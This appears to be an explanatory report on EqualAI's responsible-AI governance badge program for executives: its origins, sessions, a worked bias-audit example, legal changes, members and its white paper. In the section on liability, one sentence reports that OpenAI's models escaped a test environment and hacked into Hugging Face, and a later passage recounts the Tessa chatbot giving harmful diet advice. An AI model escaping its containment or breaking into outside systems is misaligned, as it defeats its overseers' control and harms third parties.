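# The EqualAI Badge Program: responsible AI governance training for senior executives

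## What is the EqualAI badge, and why was it created?

The EqualAI Badge Program for Responsible AI Governance is a course that trains senior executives to set up and run controls over the artificial intelligence their companies build, buy or use. EqualAI, an American nonprofit, launched it with the World Economic Forum in 2021. Executives take the program in cohorts, and those who complete it receive the badge, a credential from EqualAI. EqualAI defined "responsible AI" in 2023 as AI that is safe, inclusive and effective for all possible end users.

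The EqualAI badge program is for senior executives at companies that develop AI or use it "for critical functions", according to the fullest public account of the program, a web page advertising a September 2023 cohort. Participants learn how to build and maintain AI governance, join a network of executives with similar duties, and earn the badge for having learned best practices. EqualAI also says the program will help executives make their brand known for responsible and inclusive conduct. In early 2022 the course consisted of six monthly sessions, as Miriam Vogel, EqualAI's president and chief executive, explained in LivePerson's *Managing AI chatbots to be less discriminatory* (2022).

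AI governance means the rules, roles, reviews and records that control how an organization builds, buys and uses AI. For example, a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants needs people to decide whether the company may use it, check whether it marks down women or older applicants without good reason, and respond when a rejected applicant complains. In a company without AI governance, nobody may do these jobs, or they may fall to the manager who signed the purchase order.

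*Testimony of Miriam Vogel* (2021), written evidence to a task force of the US House of Representatives, lists elements of governance that fit the retailer well. The company chooses which biases to test for, at what stages and how often, and records the results. It also names one person to take responsibility and handle questions and complaints. *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'*, a July 2022 article by Kay Firth-Butterfield and Vogel, adds a questionnaire for teams that plan to launch an AI product, an ethics committee to take up poor scores, and routine audits that test the system with hypothetical cases. The retailer's auditor might submit two invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the rankings.

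### From a campaign on bias to a course for executives

EqualAI began as a campaign about gender. Robert LoCascio launched it at the Cannes advertising festival on June 19, 2018. He was the founder and then chief executive of LivePerson, which sells chatbot and messaging software to consumer brands. In the announcement, LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018), LoCascio said that women held less than 30% of research positions worldwide and fewer than 20% of technical roles at the largest technology companies. The worry was that AI would pick up unconscious assumptions from the people who build it and society's older ones from its data. LivePerson promised a report that September with practical steps for businesses, so the campaign aimed to influence company practice from the start.

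In an open letter dated one day before the launch, LoCascio and four well-known allies called for a set of standards for AI (Cassell, Huffington and colleagues, 2018). The allies were Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University, the entrepreneurs Arianna Huffington and Martha Lane Fox, and Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales. Four years later, LivePerson (2022) described EqualAI as an independent nonprofit supported by corporate members, including LivePerson. There, LoCascio mentioned LivePerson's "key role investing in" the effort but gave no figure.

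Vogel joined EqualAI as its first executive director in December 2018. She was a lawyer who had worked in all three branches of the federal government, according to LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018). At the White House under President Obama, she led the Equal Pay Task Force, which promoted equal pay for women. At the Department of Justice, she led the creation of implicit bias training for federal law enforcement. An implicit bias is a stereotype or association that unintentionally affects a person's judgment. Vogel connected this work to AI in her testimony, where she described implicit bias in AI as an old problem in a new medium, "now at scale". Like the badge program, the law enforcement training tried to change how an institution treats people by teaching those who hold authority in it.

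In August 2020, before it offered the course, EqualAI (2020) challenged the many companies that had issued statements supporting the Black Lives Matter movement to go further and sign its Pledge to Reduce Bias in AI. Signers promised to test and regularly retest their AI for unconscious bias, take appropriate and lawful action on harmful patterns they found, and ask their vendors and partners to sign too. The first signers included the health insurer Humana, the hiring-software firm Pymetrics, the delivery company Postmates, Cognizant and LivePerson. Sheppard Mullin (2021) announced in January 2021 that it was the first law firm to sign.

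The pledge does not prescribe a particular test, assign anyone at the company to run one, or require the company to report back to EqualAI. A chief executive could sign it in good faith without knowing what to do next. Vogel seems to have seen it as a first step. According to a 2021 news article excerpted on the website of WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm where she had been general counsel, she hoped "to eventually launch a certification program for responsible AI governance". In the meantime, EqualAI asked companies to sign the pledge.

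EqualAI launched the badge program within the year. In her testimony of October 13, 2021, Vogel said EqualAI had "just launched" it, and in a February 2022 interview with LivePerson she dated the launch to the previous September. Her statements are the best evidence for the date because the announcements on EqualAI's website cover the founding, the pledge and several appointments, but not the launch. Vogel said EqualAI first consulted academics, companies and other experts about good practice, then built the course from what it learned. Another cohort was due to start in early 2022.

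### The argument for training executives

Vogel gave her testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services' task force on artificial intelligence. She mentions the badge program in one sentence, as an example of how EqualAI helps businesses, but the surrounding pages contain the reasoning for it.

Vogel says that companies using AI in hiring, lending or health care decisions are "effectively AI companies", and that many of them do not know it. EqualAI's first task is often to help a company accept this. What she calls EqualAI's operating thesis is that bias can enter wherever people shape a system: when they choose the problem, design the system, collect the data, develop the product and test it. Each team brings only its own experience and imagination, and historical data reinforces whatever the team has missed. Vogel's example is mortgage lending, where algorithms that use proxies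 for race and class to judge creditworthiness reproduce the country's history of housing discrimination. The people who cause the harm may not realize it, and the people harmed cannot see how the system reached its answer. She therefore wants companies to manage risk at every stage of a system's life, under a governance plan.

In their 2022 article, Firth-Butterfield and Vogel explain more clearly why senior executives should be responsible for the plan. They write that companies too often leave technology to the IT department, when the knowledge they need is spread across the company. The head of innovation knows how the company develops AI, the head of human resources knows where it already uses AI on staff and applicants, and the general counsel knows what could lead to a lawsuit. These people meet only at the senior executive level. Firth-Butterfield and Vogel add that clear accountability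 among top executives will reduce the company's liability.

Vogel compared AI with cybersecurity. She told the task force that two decades earlier most companies had not realized they needed plans against network intrusion, but that by 2021 they widely accepted this, and she expected AI to follow the same course. The comparison is persuasive about awareness but less helpful about motive. A company that is hacked is itself a victim and has every reason to prevent another break-in, whereas the biased decisions in Vogel's examples mostly hurt people outside the company, who may never find out. Companies could well be slower to act on bias than they were on hacking unless something pushes them. Vogel did ask Congress to make clear that employment discrimination laws apply equally to decisions that rest on AI, and she supported mandates for auditable AI in pivotal functions. In 2021, EqualAI was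 therefore offering the badge program as a voluntary measure while also making a case for legal requirements.

### The World Economic Forum's part

Since the beginning, EqualAI has described the program as a collaboration with the Forum, and Vogel told Congress the same. The Forum's contribution is harder to establish, but most of what is visible came through Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and former judge who was the Forum's head of artificial intelligence. The 2023 program page lists her and Vogel as leaders of the opening session, on why bias in AI matters to executives and their companies. She also co-hosted EqualAI's podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, and wrote the July 2022 article with Vogel.

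That article appeared on the Forum's website. In it, Firth-Butterfield and Vogel describe making responsible AI a reality as "our shared goal" through the badge program, and they recommend the program to companies as one option for training. The Forum attached a notice that the views were the author's alone, so the article is good evidence that Firth-Butterfield was involved but weaker evidence that the Forum endorsed the program. There is no public record of whether the Forum paid for any of the program, wrote any of its material or had a say in who earns the badge. In describing how the course came about, Vogel credits EqualAI's work with outside experts and mentions no separate role for the Forum in the design.

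Firth-Butterfield has since left her post at the World Economic Forum. The Forum's author page, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, describes her as its former head of AI. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a speaker profile for a 2023 conference, lists her as chief executive of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, a separate center in the Forum's network. The September 2023 session list still gives her old title, which may already have been out of date.

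The collaboration outlasted her departure, at least in name. On a copy of its home page that includes material from 2024, EqualAI still invited readers to join the next cohort "in collaboration with the World Economic Forum". A copy from May 2026 has a similar invitation but doesn't mention the Forum. EqualAI's current description of the podcast *In AI We Trust?* also lists Vogel as the only host. These omissions suggest that the collaboration may have ended, but neither organization is known to have said so.

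### From bias to governance and competitive advantage

EqualAI's stated purpose has changed considerably since 2018. The early campaign was about gender bias, and by 2020 the pledge covered unconscious bias against people of color, women, the elderly and others. The first line of an older mission statement, EqualAI's *Our mission is to work with companies, policy makers and experts*, includes reducing bias. EqualAI supplied a newer statement when it joined the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, research institutes and civil society groups. That statement omits bias and focuses on helping institutions "implement effective AI governance frameworks" and building trust through governance, AI literacy and industry collaboration.

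Small edits to EqualAI's home page reflect the same change. In the copy with 2024 material, EqualAI invites companies to become members and so "reduce bias in AI systems"; in the May 2026 copy, it has replaced "bias" with "harms". It has also removed the invitation to take the pledge from the list of things a visitor can do, and cut the closing appeal to help remove unconscious biases. Near the top, it has added a governance guide for company boards, with the slogan "Turn AI Governance Into a Competitive Advantage". Vogel made a similar point in Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI’s President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, where she predicted that companies would stop treating governance as a matter of compliance and start treating it as "competitive infrastructure". A 2026 conference biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, credits EqualAI with enabling broader adoption of AI.

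EqualAI made the commercial argument early on, though. In the February 2022 interview with LivePerson, Vogel said that a company with responsible AI governance has "a competitive advantage", because it can serve more customers, earn their trust and run less risk of a discrimination suit. EqualAI had also called itself "AI net-positive" in 2021. It used the commercial argument to support its argument about bias then, but now it usually presents the commercial argument by itself.

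Vogel has recently argued for corporate AI governance largely on the grounds of liability. In its board guide, EqualAI (2026) quotes her calling governance "a legal and business imperative" and recommends that companies first list how they use AI, including uses that nobody authorized. She expanded on the point in July 2026, the week news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fox Business' *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns*, she said that governance was not keeping pace with innovation, citing a World Economic Forum finding that fewer than 1% of companies have strong AI governance and a McKinsey finding that fewer than a third have any.

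The Hugging Face break-in was a developer's failure, as Vogel acknowledged, but most of the companies she wants to reach are deployers, which use other firms' AI in health care, finance or infrastructure. She argued that courts increasingly hold deployers liable because they are the last to handle the system and the customers are theirs. If she is right, the retailer with the hiring tool cannot count on the vendor to take the blame. However, the article cites no court case to support her claim, and EqualAI offers programs in what she says companies lack.

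In the same interview, Fox Business reported that EqualAI wants companies to do five things when they govern agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence: know which AI tools staff use, share accountability across leaders and divisions, put written principles into practice, test on a regular schedule, and teach staff and customers about AI. The framework in Vogel's 2021 testimony also had five parts. Three concerned people: bringing a wider range of them into computing, hiring and promoting fairly, and having under-represented groups test products before release. The other two were evaluating data and testing systems. Routine testing is the clearest overlap between the two lists. The areas reported in 2026 do not include the composition of the teams that build AI, which was the founders' main concern in 2018. EqualAI does not explain the change in any of these statements.

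## What do executives learn in the program?

The most detailed public syllabus of the program is the session list for the September 2023 cohort, which EqualAI advertised while it was shifting its focus from bias to governance. The list gives a title and leaders for each of the seven sessions but does not describe the content. Four of the titles contain the word "bias". Readers have to infer the content from the titles, the leaders' jobs and, for Vogel, Firth-Butterfield and Cathy O'Neil, their other writing.

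### Why bias matters, and to whom

Vogel and Firth-Butterfield's opening session on bias should presumably help an executive decide whether AI governance deserves a budget and a senior person in charge. Vogel's 2021 testimony gives a reason to make that budget recurring. She says a company has to keep testing a system because it can pick up new biases as it takes in new data. She overstates this a little, since many models stay fixed until the developer updates them. But repeated testing still makes sense because job applicants change and the vendor may change the software.

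O'Neil led the second session, "Ethical matrix for creating AI". She is a mathematician, the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction* and the founder of ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms. Companies tend to judge a system by its accuracy, efficiency or profit, and they commonly overlook that the people it affects may have other concerns. The matrix addresses this problem, and an executive can use it to decide which harms the company must deal with first.

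O'Neil's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?", as she explained in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. The auditor first defines the use case, including who uses the system, on whom, and to make what decision. People from each affected group then tell the auditor how the system could harm or help them. The auditor then measures their concerns and decides which are most urgent.

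*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article from O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains how to turn the answers into a table. The rows are stakeholders, including everyone the system affects and the people who build and deploy it, and the columns are their concerns. The auditor judges each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would hurt and how badly, and checks whether any law applies. Red means a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the system breaks a hard constraint, yellow means a lesser worry, and green means the system serves that stakeholder well. ORCAA based the method on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

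### A worked example: the hiring filter

The following example is an illustration, not program material. Suppose the retailer's hiring software screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and passes 48 from the first and 30 from the second. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 0.625. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which the lowest group's pass rate should be at least 0.8 of the highest group's. The software falls well short of this and would have had to pass at least 39 applicants from the second group to meet it.

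The ratio alerts the retailer to a gap between two groups, and that is all it can do. A simple matrix for the same filter might look like this:

| Stakeholder | The filter rejects someone who could do the job | Nobody can explain a rejection | Hiring is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the first group | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Applicants from the second group | Red: they fail far more often, perhaps unlawfully | Yellow | Green |
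| Applicants with a career break for illness | Red: the filter may reject all of them | Red: they cannot contest the reason | Yellow: a quick answer, but often a wrong one |
| Store managers | Yellow: they miss good staff | Yellow: they cannot answer complaints | Green |

The colors here are guesses, whereas a real audit would base them on interviews and data. Still, the third row shows what the matrix adds. People who have taken time off for illness may belong to either group, so the filter could reject all of them without changing the ratio. The retailer would find the problem only by asking who else the filter might hurt.

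The second row of the matrix also raises the harder question of whether the two groups are equally qualified. Explainable Fairness, a companion method from O'Neil's firm, addresses this by comparing people who are alike on the factors that legitimately matter for the decision. Suppose the filter requires two years of unbroken retail experience, and that 60 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second have it. Of those applicants, 48 in the first group (80%) and 30 in the second (75%) pass. The ratio of the pass rates rises to about 0.94, well above four-fifths.

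The retailer could conclude that experience explains most of the gap. But that defense works only if the job really requires *unbroken* experience, and that requirement shuts out everyone in the third row. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East treats such disputes as questions of ethics and policy that no formula can settle. When Colorado's insurance regulator drafted testing rules with ORCAA's help, it had to decide which factors could fairly explain racial differences in life insurance. It allowed insurers to account for policy type, death benefit amount, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use.

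A company also needs to consider the number of applicants before it decides how urgent a gap in pass rates is. If the filter treated both groups alike, a standard statistical test shows that a gap as large as 48 against 30 would arise by chance about once in 110 trials. With 50 applicants in each group and passes of 24 and 15, the ratio is still 0.625, but such a gap would arise by chance about once in 15 trials.

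The matrix depends on whom the auditor asks, and O'Neil's firm accepts that no company can find a representative for every point of view. It also has no rule for weighing one red cell against another. If fixing the second row would slow hiring for the store managers, an executive still has to decide which concern takes priority.

### From biased data to a launch decision

Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor and the author of *Artificial Unintelligence*, led the third session, on how classism, racism and sexism carry over into AI. The session should help executives decide whether to trust a data set for a particular purpose.

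Credit scores are a good example, which comes from O'Neil's firm rather than Broussard. Mortgage payments have long counted toward Americans' FICO scores, but rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. The scores therefore favor homeowners, and decades of racist lending helped determine who owns a home. The scores do contain information about a borrower's reliability, but they also reflect some of that history, so they are not the neutral measure a lender may take them to be.

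The fourth session, "Is your AI safe to launch? How to assess ethical risks in AI features", moves from data to products. Its leader, Kathy Baxter, was principal architect of ethical AI practice at Salesforce, a business software company. The executive has to decide whether to launch, delay or drop a feature. The title suits a company that builds software better than one that buys it. The retailer would face the equivalent decision before signing the contract, when it can still demand test results from the vendor.

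Jen Gennai, head of responsible innovation at Google, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, then covered "lessons learned and tools to detect bias". EqualAI does not name the tools. Executives applying this session would probably need to decide what to measure, which tools to use and who should run them. Both leaders' companies had large technical staffs and access to their own models, so some of their experience may not have transferred easily to a retailer that can only run test cases through another company's product.

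### The law and where it is heading

The sixth session covered the role of lawyers and laws in reducing bias. Its leaders were Vogel; Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology; Lee Tiedrich, a partner at the law firm Covington; and Andrew Burt, co-founder of BNH and chief legal officer of Immuta. A company can break discrimination law without intending to, so an executive needs to decide when to involve lawyers and what evidence to keep.

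For example, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination, including some hiring practices that look neutral but screen out one group more than another. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the person suing must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Our retailer would have to defend its requirement of two unbroken years of experience in this way.

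This part of the course may be the most out of date. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which also describe how an employer can justify a test. In July 2026, the EEOC listed plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November and the change taking effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal government's personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, after a Justice Department opinion that their approach conflicts with Title VII.

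Even if the EEOC completes its plan, Title VII will still allow private plaintiffs to sue over disparities, and several states are adding their own rules. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law applies the same question to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Executives who learned only to check for the 0.8 threshold in 2023 may soon need a different test, but Burrows' question will still apply.

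The last session covered the AI policy landscape. David Dorfman and Sam Mulopulos came from Congress, Dora Hughes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, and Reva Schwartz from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she had co-written a proposal on managing bias in AI. Companies have to decide how far to prepare for rules that do not yet exist. One option is to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for mapping, measuring and managing each system's risks under an overall governance structure. O'Neil fits her own methods into this framework. The ethical matrix maps risks, Explainable Fairness measures one kind of risk, and a set of monitors, which she compares to an airplane cockpit, helps a company manage risks.

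### The governance steps EqualAI recommends

The session titles are mostly about recognizing problems. EqualAI's leaders set out what a company should do about them in two documents from the program's first year. The earlier is the framework in Vogel's 2021 testimony, which has five "pillars":

1. Invest in the pipeline. Support computing education so that a wider range of people can build AI.
2. Hire and promote with your values. Train managers to recognize implicit bias, keep people involved in decisions, and check any AI used in hiring or promotion.
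3. Evaluate your data. Ask how representative the data is, whether the model accounts for biases, how accurate its predictions are, and for whom the system could fail.
4. Test your AI. Check it routinely and investigate unexpected results.
5. Redefine the team. Before release, have the product tested by and for people whom its creators or its data under-represent.

The last question under the third pillar is almost identical to O'Neil's opening question, and Vogel's discussion of data links to the website of O'Neil's firm. These connections make it more likely that the matrix session was part of EqualAI's general approach rather than just a guest lecture.

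Firth-Butterfield and Vogel's 2022 article sets out the approach as a management routine. Senior managers agree on principles for using AI, then write a framework that applies them to how the company uses it. They name an executive to oversee the framework, with a support team that includes engineers, lawyers, designers and sales staff, and they make the work part of those people's performance reviews. The company tests its systems at several stages and documents what it finds, including gaps in the training data, so that later testers and users know where a system may fail. It trains staff throughout the company in AI ethics and makes the questionnaire for new products mandatory.

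A retailer that followed all this would know who was responsible for the hiring filter and would have records of its tests. But neither document sets a pass mark, so the company could follow every step, record a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the filter. Executives need some method for deciding what is unacceptable, and O'Neil's is the only one in the 2023 list that EqualAI names.

### Hours, format and assessment

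The 2023 list consists of an introduction and six sessions, which fits the six monthly sessions Vogel described in early 2022. EqualAI's *Responsible AI Summit* describes the annual summit as "a culmination" of the program, where badge holders meet other leaders in the field. In 2023, summit participants worked on a common governance framework, which led to a white paper. In 2024, participants worked on the obstacles to putting such frameworks into practice. Attending the summit may therefore have been part of the program, but EqualAI does not say whether it was required to earn the badge.

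On its 2023 program page, EqualAI does not give the total hours or say whether sessions are online, and it mentions no exam, project or minimum attendance. For comparison, Georgetown University's *Certificate in AI Governance and Compliance* requires 32 contact hours and ends with a capstone project. If EqualAI's seven sessions last an hour or two each, which is only a guess, they total 7 to 14 hours.

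EqualAI still offers the program. Its January 2026 *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* advertises a certification and a community of executives, but again doesn't mention hours or an assessment. It also lists a separate course for lawyers. The current sessions may well differ from those of 2023.

### Generative AI and agents

The 2023 cohort began less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and none of the session titles mentions generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The speakers may have discussed it anyway, but the titles suggest a course about systems that sort and score people, where the main danger is an unfair result. A company that deploys a chatbot also has to worry about false answers, leaked data and users who trick the system. If the company uses an AI agent to email applicants or change records, it must decide what the agent may access, which actions need a person's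 approval and who can stop the agent.

The ethical matrix adapts reasonably well to chatbots. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot Tessa after it gave users harmful diet advice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East sketches a matrix for Tessa with two red concerns: toxic advice could hurt users with eating disorders, and a public failure could destroy trust in the association. ORCAA would have had testers try to provoke such advice and regularly checked the chatbot's answers against a set of correct ones. The article says this could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but the matrix was drawn after the failure was known, and the article admits that testers cannot look for risks nobody has imagined.

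O'Neil's method is harder to apply to agents because it starts by specifying a use case, and the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that its user does not have to specify one. Her cockpit idea helps somewhat, because it assumes continuous monitoring with limits that trigger a response. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the same methods, distinguishes between warning and intervening. A warning may be enough for a hiring filter if a manager reviews the scores the following week, but an agent may already have sent 500 rejection emails by then.

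EqualAI's board playbook gives a partial idea of what the program may cover, though it is advice for directors, not a syllabus for the badge. It has four steps. First, the board has the company list its AI uses and rank them by risk; those involving decisions on jobs, housing, health care and similar matters may rank highest. Second, the board decides who will oversee AI, perhaps a board committee or a chief AI officer. Third, it checks that management has working policies, which EqualAI arranges around the NIST framework. Fourth, it educates directors and staff and gives employees and customers a way to raise concerns. The inventory would be new to many companies, since only 23% of directors in a 2025 survey cited by EqualAI said their boards had audited where the company uses AI.

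Several of the playbook's policies would be useful for chatbots and agents. It calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy a system, limits on its intended use, defined roles for human oversight, checks on outside vendors, plans for incidents and a safe way to retire a system. These policies go well beyond the 2023 titles. But the playbook never names generative AI or AI agents, and its advice goes no further than having a policy. A director would learn to ask whether the retailer has an incident plan, but not whether its recruiting agent should send a rejection without a manager's approval.

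In July 2026, EqualAI gave Fox Business five areas for governing agents. These come closer because they start from the agents, but as reported they do not cover permissions, approval or how to stop an agent that goes wrong.

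## Who takes part, and what have they produced together?

There is no public list of everyone who has taken the program, but EqualAI has named at least six participants. Its 2023 program page quotes Meghna Sinha, vice president of AI and data at Verizon; Reggie Townsend, director of data ethics at the analytics software company SAS; and Mukesh Dalal, chief AI officer at the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker. An episode of EqualAI's podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, features three more alumni: Xuning (Mike) Tang of Verizon; Diya Wynn of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business; and Catherine Goetz of LivePerson.

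Their jobs vary more than the phrase "senior executives" suggests. Goetz was LivePerson's global head of inclusion strategy, while Techstrong.ai's *EqualAI Releases a Report Containing Six Pillars of Responsible AI Use* describes Tang only as a computer scientist. A mixed group makes sense if, as Firth-Butterfield and Vogel argued, the knowledge a company needs is spread across its departments. But all six worked for established companies, most of them very large. In its board playbook, EqualAI says its governance models have also reached "savvy startups", but it doesn't name any.

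EqualAI does not publish the number of cohorts, their size or the fee. Its public statements suggest at least three cohorts by September 2023, and probably four: one at the launch in 2021, one due in early 2022, one that met before the October 2023 white paper, and one advertised for September 2023. EqualAI was still recruiting in 2026. Without cohort sizes, outsiders cannot estimate, even roughly, how many people hold the badge.

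### Participants, members, session leaders and summit guests

Many well-known companies are connected to the program, but there isn't evidence that all of them have sent executives to take the course. A company may instead pay for membership, provide a speaker or send someone to EqualAI's annual summit. The table below separates these roles, using EqualAI's own lists and news reports, chiefly Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* and Digital IT News' *EqualAI Summit Aligns AI leaders on Metrics for AI Governance*, which covers the 2024 summit. "Unnamed" means that a report mentions participants from the company but does not identify them.

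| Company | Program participants | Corporate member | Session leader, 2023 list | Summit guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Sinha, Tang | Yes | None | Yes |
| AWS | Wynn | Yes | None | Yes |
| SAS | Townsend | Yes | None | Yes |
| LivePerson | Goetz | Yes, in 2022 | None | Yes |
| Stanley Black & Decker | Dalal | Not on known lists | None | No record |
| PepsiCo | Unnamed | Yes | None | Yes |
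| Salesforce | Unnamed | Not on known lists | Kathy Baxter | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unnamed | Not on known lists | Natasha Crampton | Yes |
| Google and Google DeepMind | No record | Not on known lists | Jen Gennai (Google) | Yes (Google DeepMind) |
| M&T Bank | No record | Yes | None | Yes |
| Northrop Grumman | No record | Not on known lists | None | Yes |
| Starbucks, Priceline | No record | Yes | None | No record |

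The entries for Salesforce and Microsoft are uncertain because both companies supplied session leaders, so the reporters may have counted Baxter and Crampton as participants. The entries for M&T Bank and Northrop Grumman are also uncertain, because Digital IT News describes the business executives at the 2024 summit as members of the badge program but does not say which of them had taken it.

### How membership leads to the program

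A company that joins EqualAI accepts the member statement in EqualAI's *Membership*. The company commits to championing responsible AI governance and to relying on best practices, "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", when it tests and evaluates its AI. It also agrees to favor partners who share its values and to keep looking for new ways to test AI. The final NIST framework came out in January 2023, so the statement probably dates from that year or later.

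The statement is more specific than the 2020 pledge because it names a framework. If the retailer with the hiring filter joined, its staff would know which document to start with. However, the words "such as" leave the company free to choose another method, and EqualAI does not say that it checks what members do.

EqualAI has three membership tiers, all of which include "designated invitations" to the badge program. Sponsor members, the lowest tier, also get a newsletter, a public listing, and access to the EqualAI Forum and the course for lawyers. Core members get these benefits plus exclusive events and an interactive workshop for their company. Founding members can also help "establish certification". EqualAI does not publish prices or explain whether "certification" means the badge or some later scheme for companies. Either way, founding members would be paying to help shape a standard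 that their own staff or systems might have to meet.

Executives probably don't need EqualAI membership to take the program. In 2023, EqualAI invited executives to register and presented reserved places as a benefit of joining, which implies that non-members could also apply. Dalal's case suggests the same, since Stanley Black & Decker is on neither of the two known member lists. The first, from August 2022, includes only LivePerson, Verizon and SAS (LivePerson, 2022). The second, on EqualAI's undated membership page, includes AWS, M&T Bank, PepsiCo, SAS, Starbucks, Verizon and Priceline, but not LivePerson, the company that launched EqualAI.

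### People with several roles

Townsend has had almost every role the program offers. In May 2022, EqualAI (2022) announced that he was joining its board and that SAS was its newest corporate member. The following March, TMCnet (2023) carried an EqualAI press release in which he recommended the badge program to other organizations. He speaks as a participant on the 2023 program page, and a later episode of In AI We Trust? introduces him as an EqualAI advisor who has guided participants. His current SAS profile, *Reggie Townsend*, lists him as a board member.

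Baxter led the session on whether an AI feature is safe to launch. In July 2022, EqualAI announced that she was joining its board, where she would help keep its work with corporate members in line with best practice. The World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter* calls her a senior advisor, so she may have left the board since.

EqualAI's *Leadership*, an undated list from Baxter's time on the board, shows similar overlaps. It includes two LivePerson executives, LoCascio and general counsel Monica Greenberg, as directors. The senior advisors include O'Neil, who taught the ethical matrix and whose firm sells audits, and Victoria Espinel, who runs a trade association for software companies and has also guided participants.

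These overlaps are useful to the executives who take the course. Baxter's job was to judge ethical risks in products that Salesforce wanted to sell, so she could presumably tell participants what happens when a product team objects to a delay. Townsend had been through the program himself and was building a similar function at SAS. People in these jobs often have few colleagues who do the same work, and much of what they need to know isn't written down. Tang told the podcast that companies do better by sharing practices than by "individually trying to figure out what is the best thing to do".

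EqualAI is less independent because it relies on support from corporate members, some of which have had executives on its board, in its cohorts and among the people recommending its program. Such an organization would find it awkward to refuse the badge to a member's executive or to publish a harsh assessment of a member's AI. There is no public evidence that EqualAI has softened a judgment for this reason, but outsiders cannot check because it does not publish its criteria for awarding the badge. The arrangement is common in trade associations and works well enough for exchanging advice, but it is a weaker basis for certifying people.

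### The annual summit

The program ends with an annual summit, and EqualAI aims to produce a research paper from each one. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, cosponsored the 2024 summit in Washington. According to Digital IT News, the speakers included Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican; Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute; and EEOC commissioner Keith Sonderling. They were guests, and nothing suggests that any of them took the course.

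EqualAI calls the 2023 summit "inaugural" on its program and summit pages, which would make the 2024 summit the second, but Digital IT News calls it the third. EqualAI organized the summits and was still calling the 2023 one the first after the 2024 one had taken place, so its numbering is the better one to follow. However, the Digital IT News article reads like a press release, so "third" may also have come from EqualAI, perhaps from someone counting a smaller gathering in 2022.

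EqualAI probably held another summit in 2025, its third or fourth depending on the count. *Building Trust in AI Through*, an unofficial copy of EqualAI's home page, advertises a 2025 summit but gives no date, speakers or results. EqualAI still listed the summit among its programs in January 2026.

### The 2023 white paper

The program's best-known product is *An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework*, a 32-page white paper that EqualAI released on October 5, 2023. Techstrong.ai says it came out of seven badge program meetings that began "last May" (most likely May 2023), while EqualAI describes it as the result of the summit. Both accounts may be right, since executives could have developed ideas in the meetings and agreed on a common framework at the summit.

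*EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* (Crouse, 2023) names nine companies whose executives were co-authors: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS, Verizon, SAS, PepsiCo, LivePerson and Northrop Grumman. Most of them sell AI or software that uses it. People from government and civil society also attended the meetings, according to Techstrong.ai, but Crouse lists none of them as co-authors. The advice therefore comes from insiders, who know what a large company can realistically do but have little reason to recommend anything that would seriously restrict their own products.

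The framework has six pillars. The retailer can again serve as an illustration, though the examples here do not come from the white paper:

1. Responsible AI values and principles. The retailer decides what it will not allow software to do to job applicants.
2. Accountability and clear lines of responsibility. It names the person who can switch the hiring filter off.
3. Documentation. It records what the filter is for and what the tests found.
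4. Defined processes. Every department follows the same review before it buys an AI product.
5. Multistakeholder reviews, including underrepresented and marginalized communities. The retailer asks people with career breaks how the filter could hurt them.
6. Metrics, monitoring and reevaluation. It tracks pass rates after the launch and reconsiders the filter when they change.

The white paper's six pillars leave out computing education and hiring, which were both among Vogel's 2021 pillars. The white paper still includes underrepresented groups, but mainly as people to consult about a system, so it marks a halfway point in EqualAI's move from a focus on bias to general governance.

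Five of the 11 principles are values: privacy, transparency, a human-oriented focus, respect for individual rights and the good of society, and fairness through accountability. Another five are closer to working habits: keeping a human in the loop (people oversee the AI while it makes decisions), involving employees, developing their skills, rewarding robustness, and continuous innovation and review. The remaining principle is open innovation. A company will sometimes have to choose between principles. For instance, the retailer might want to publish how its filter ranks people to be transparent, but this would help some applicants game it. Neither Crouse nor Axios mentions a rule for settling such conflicts.

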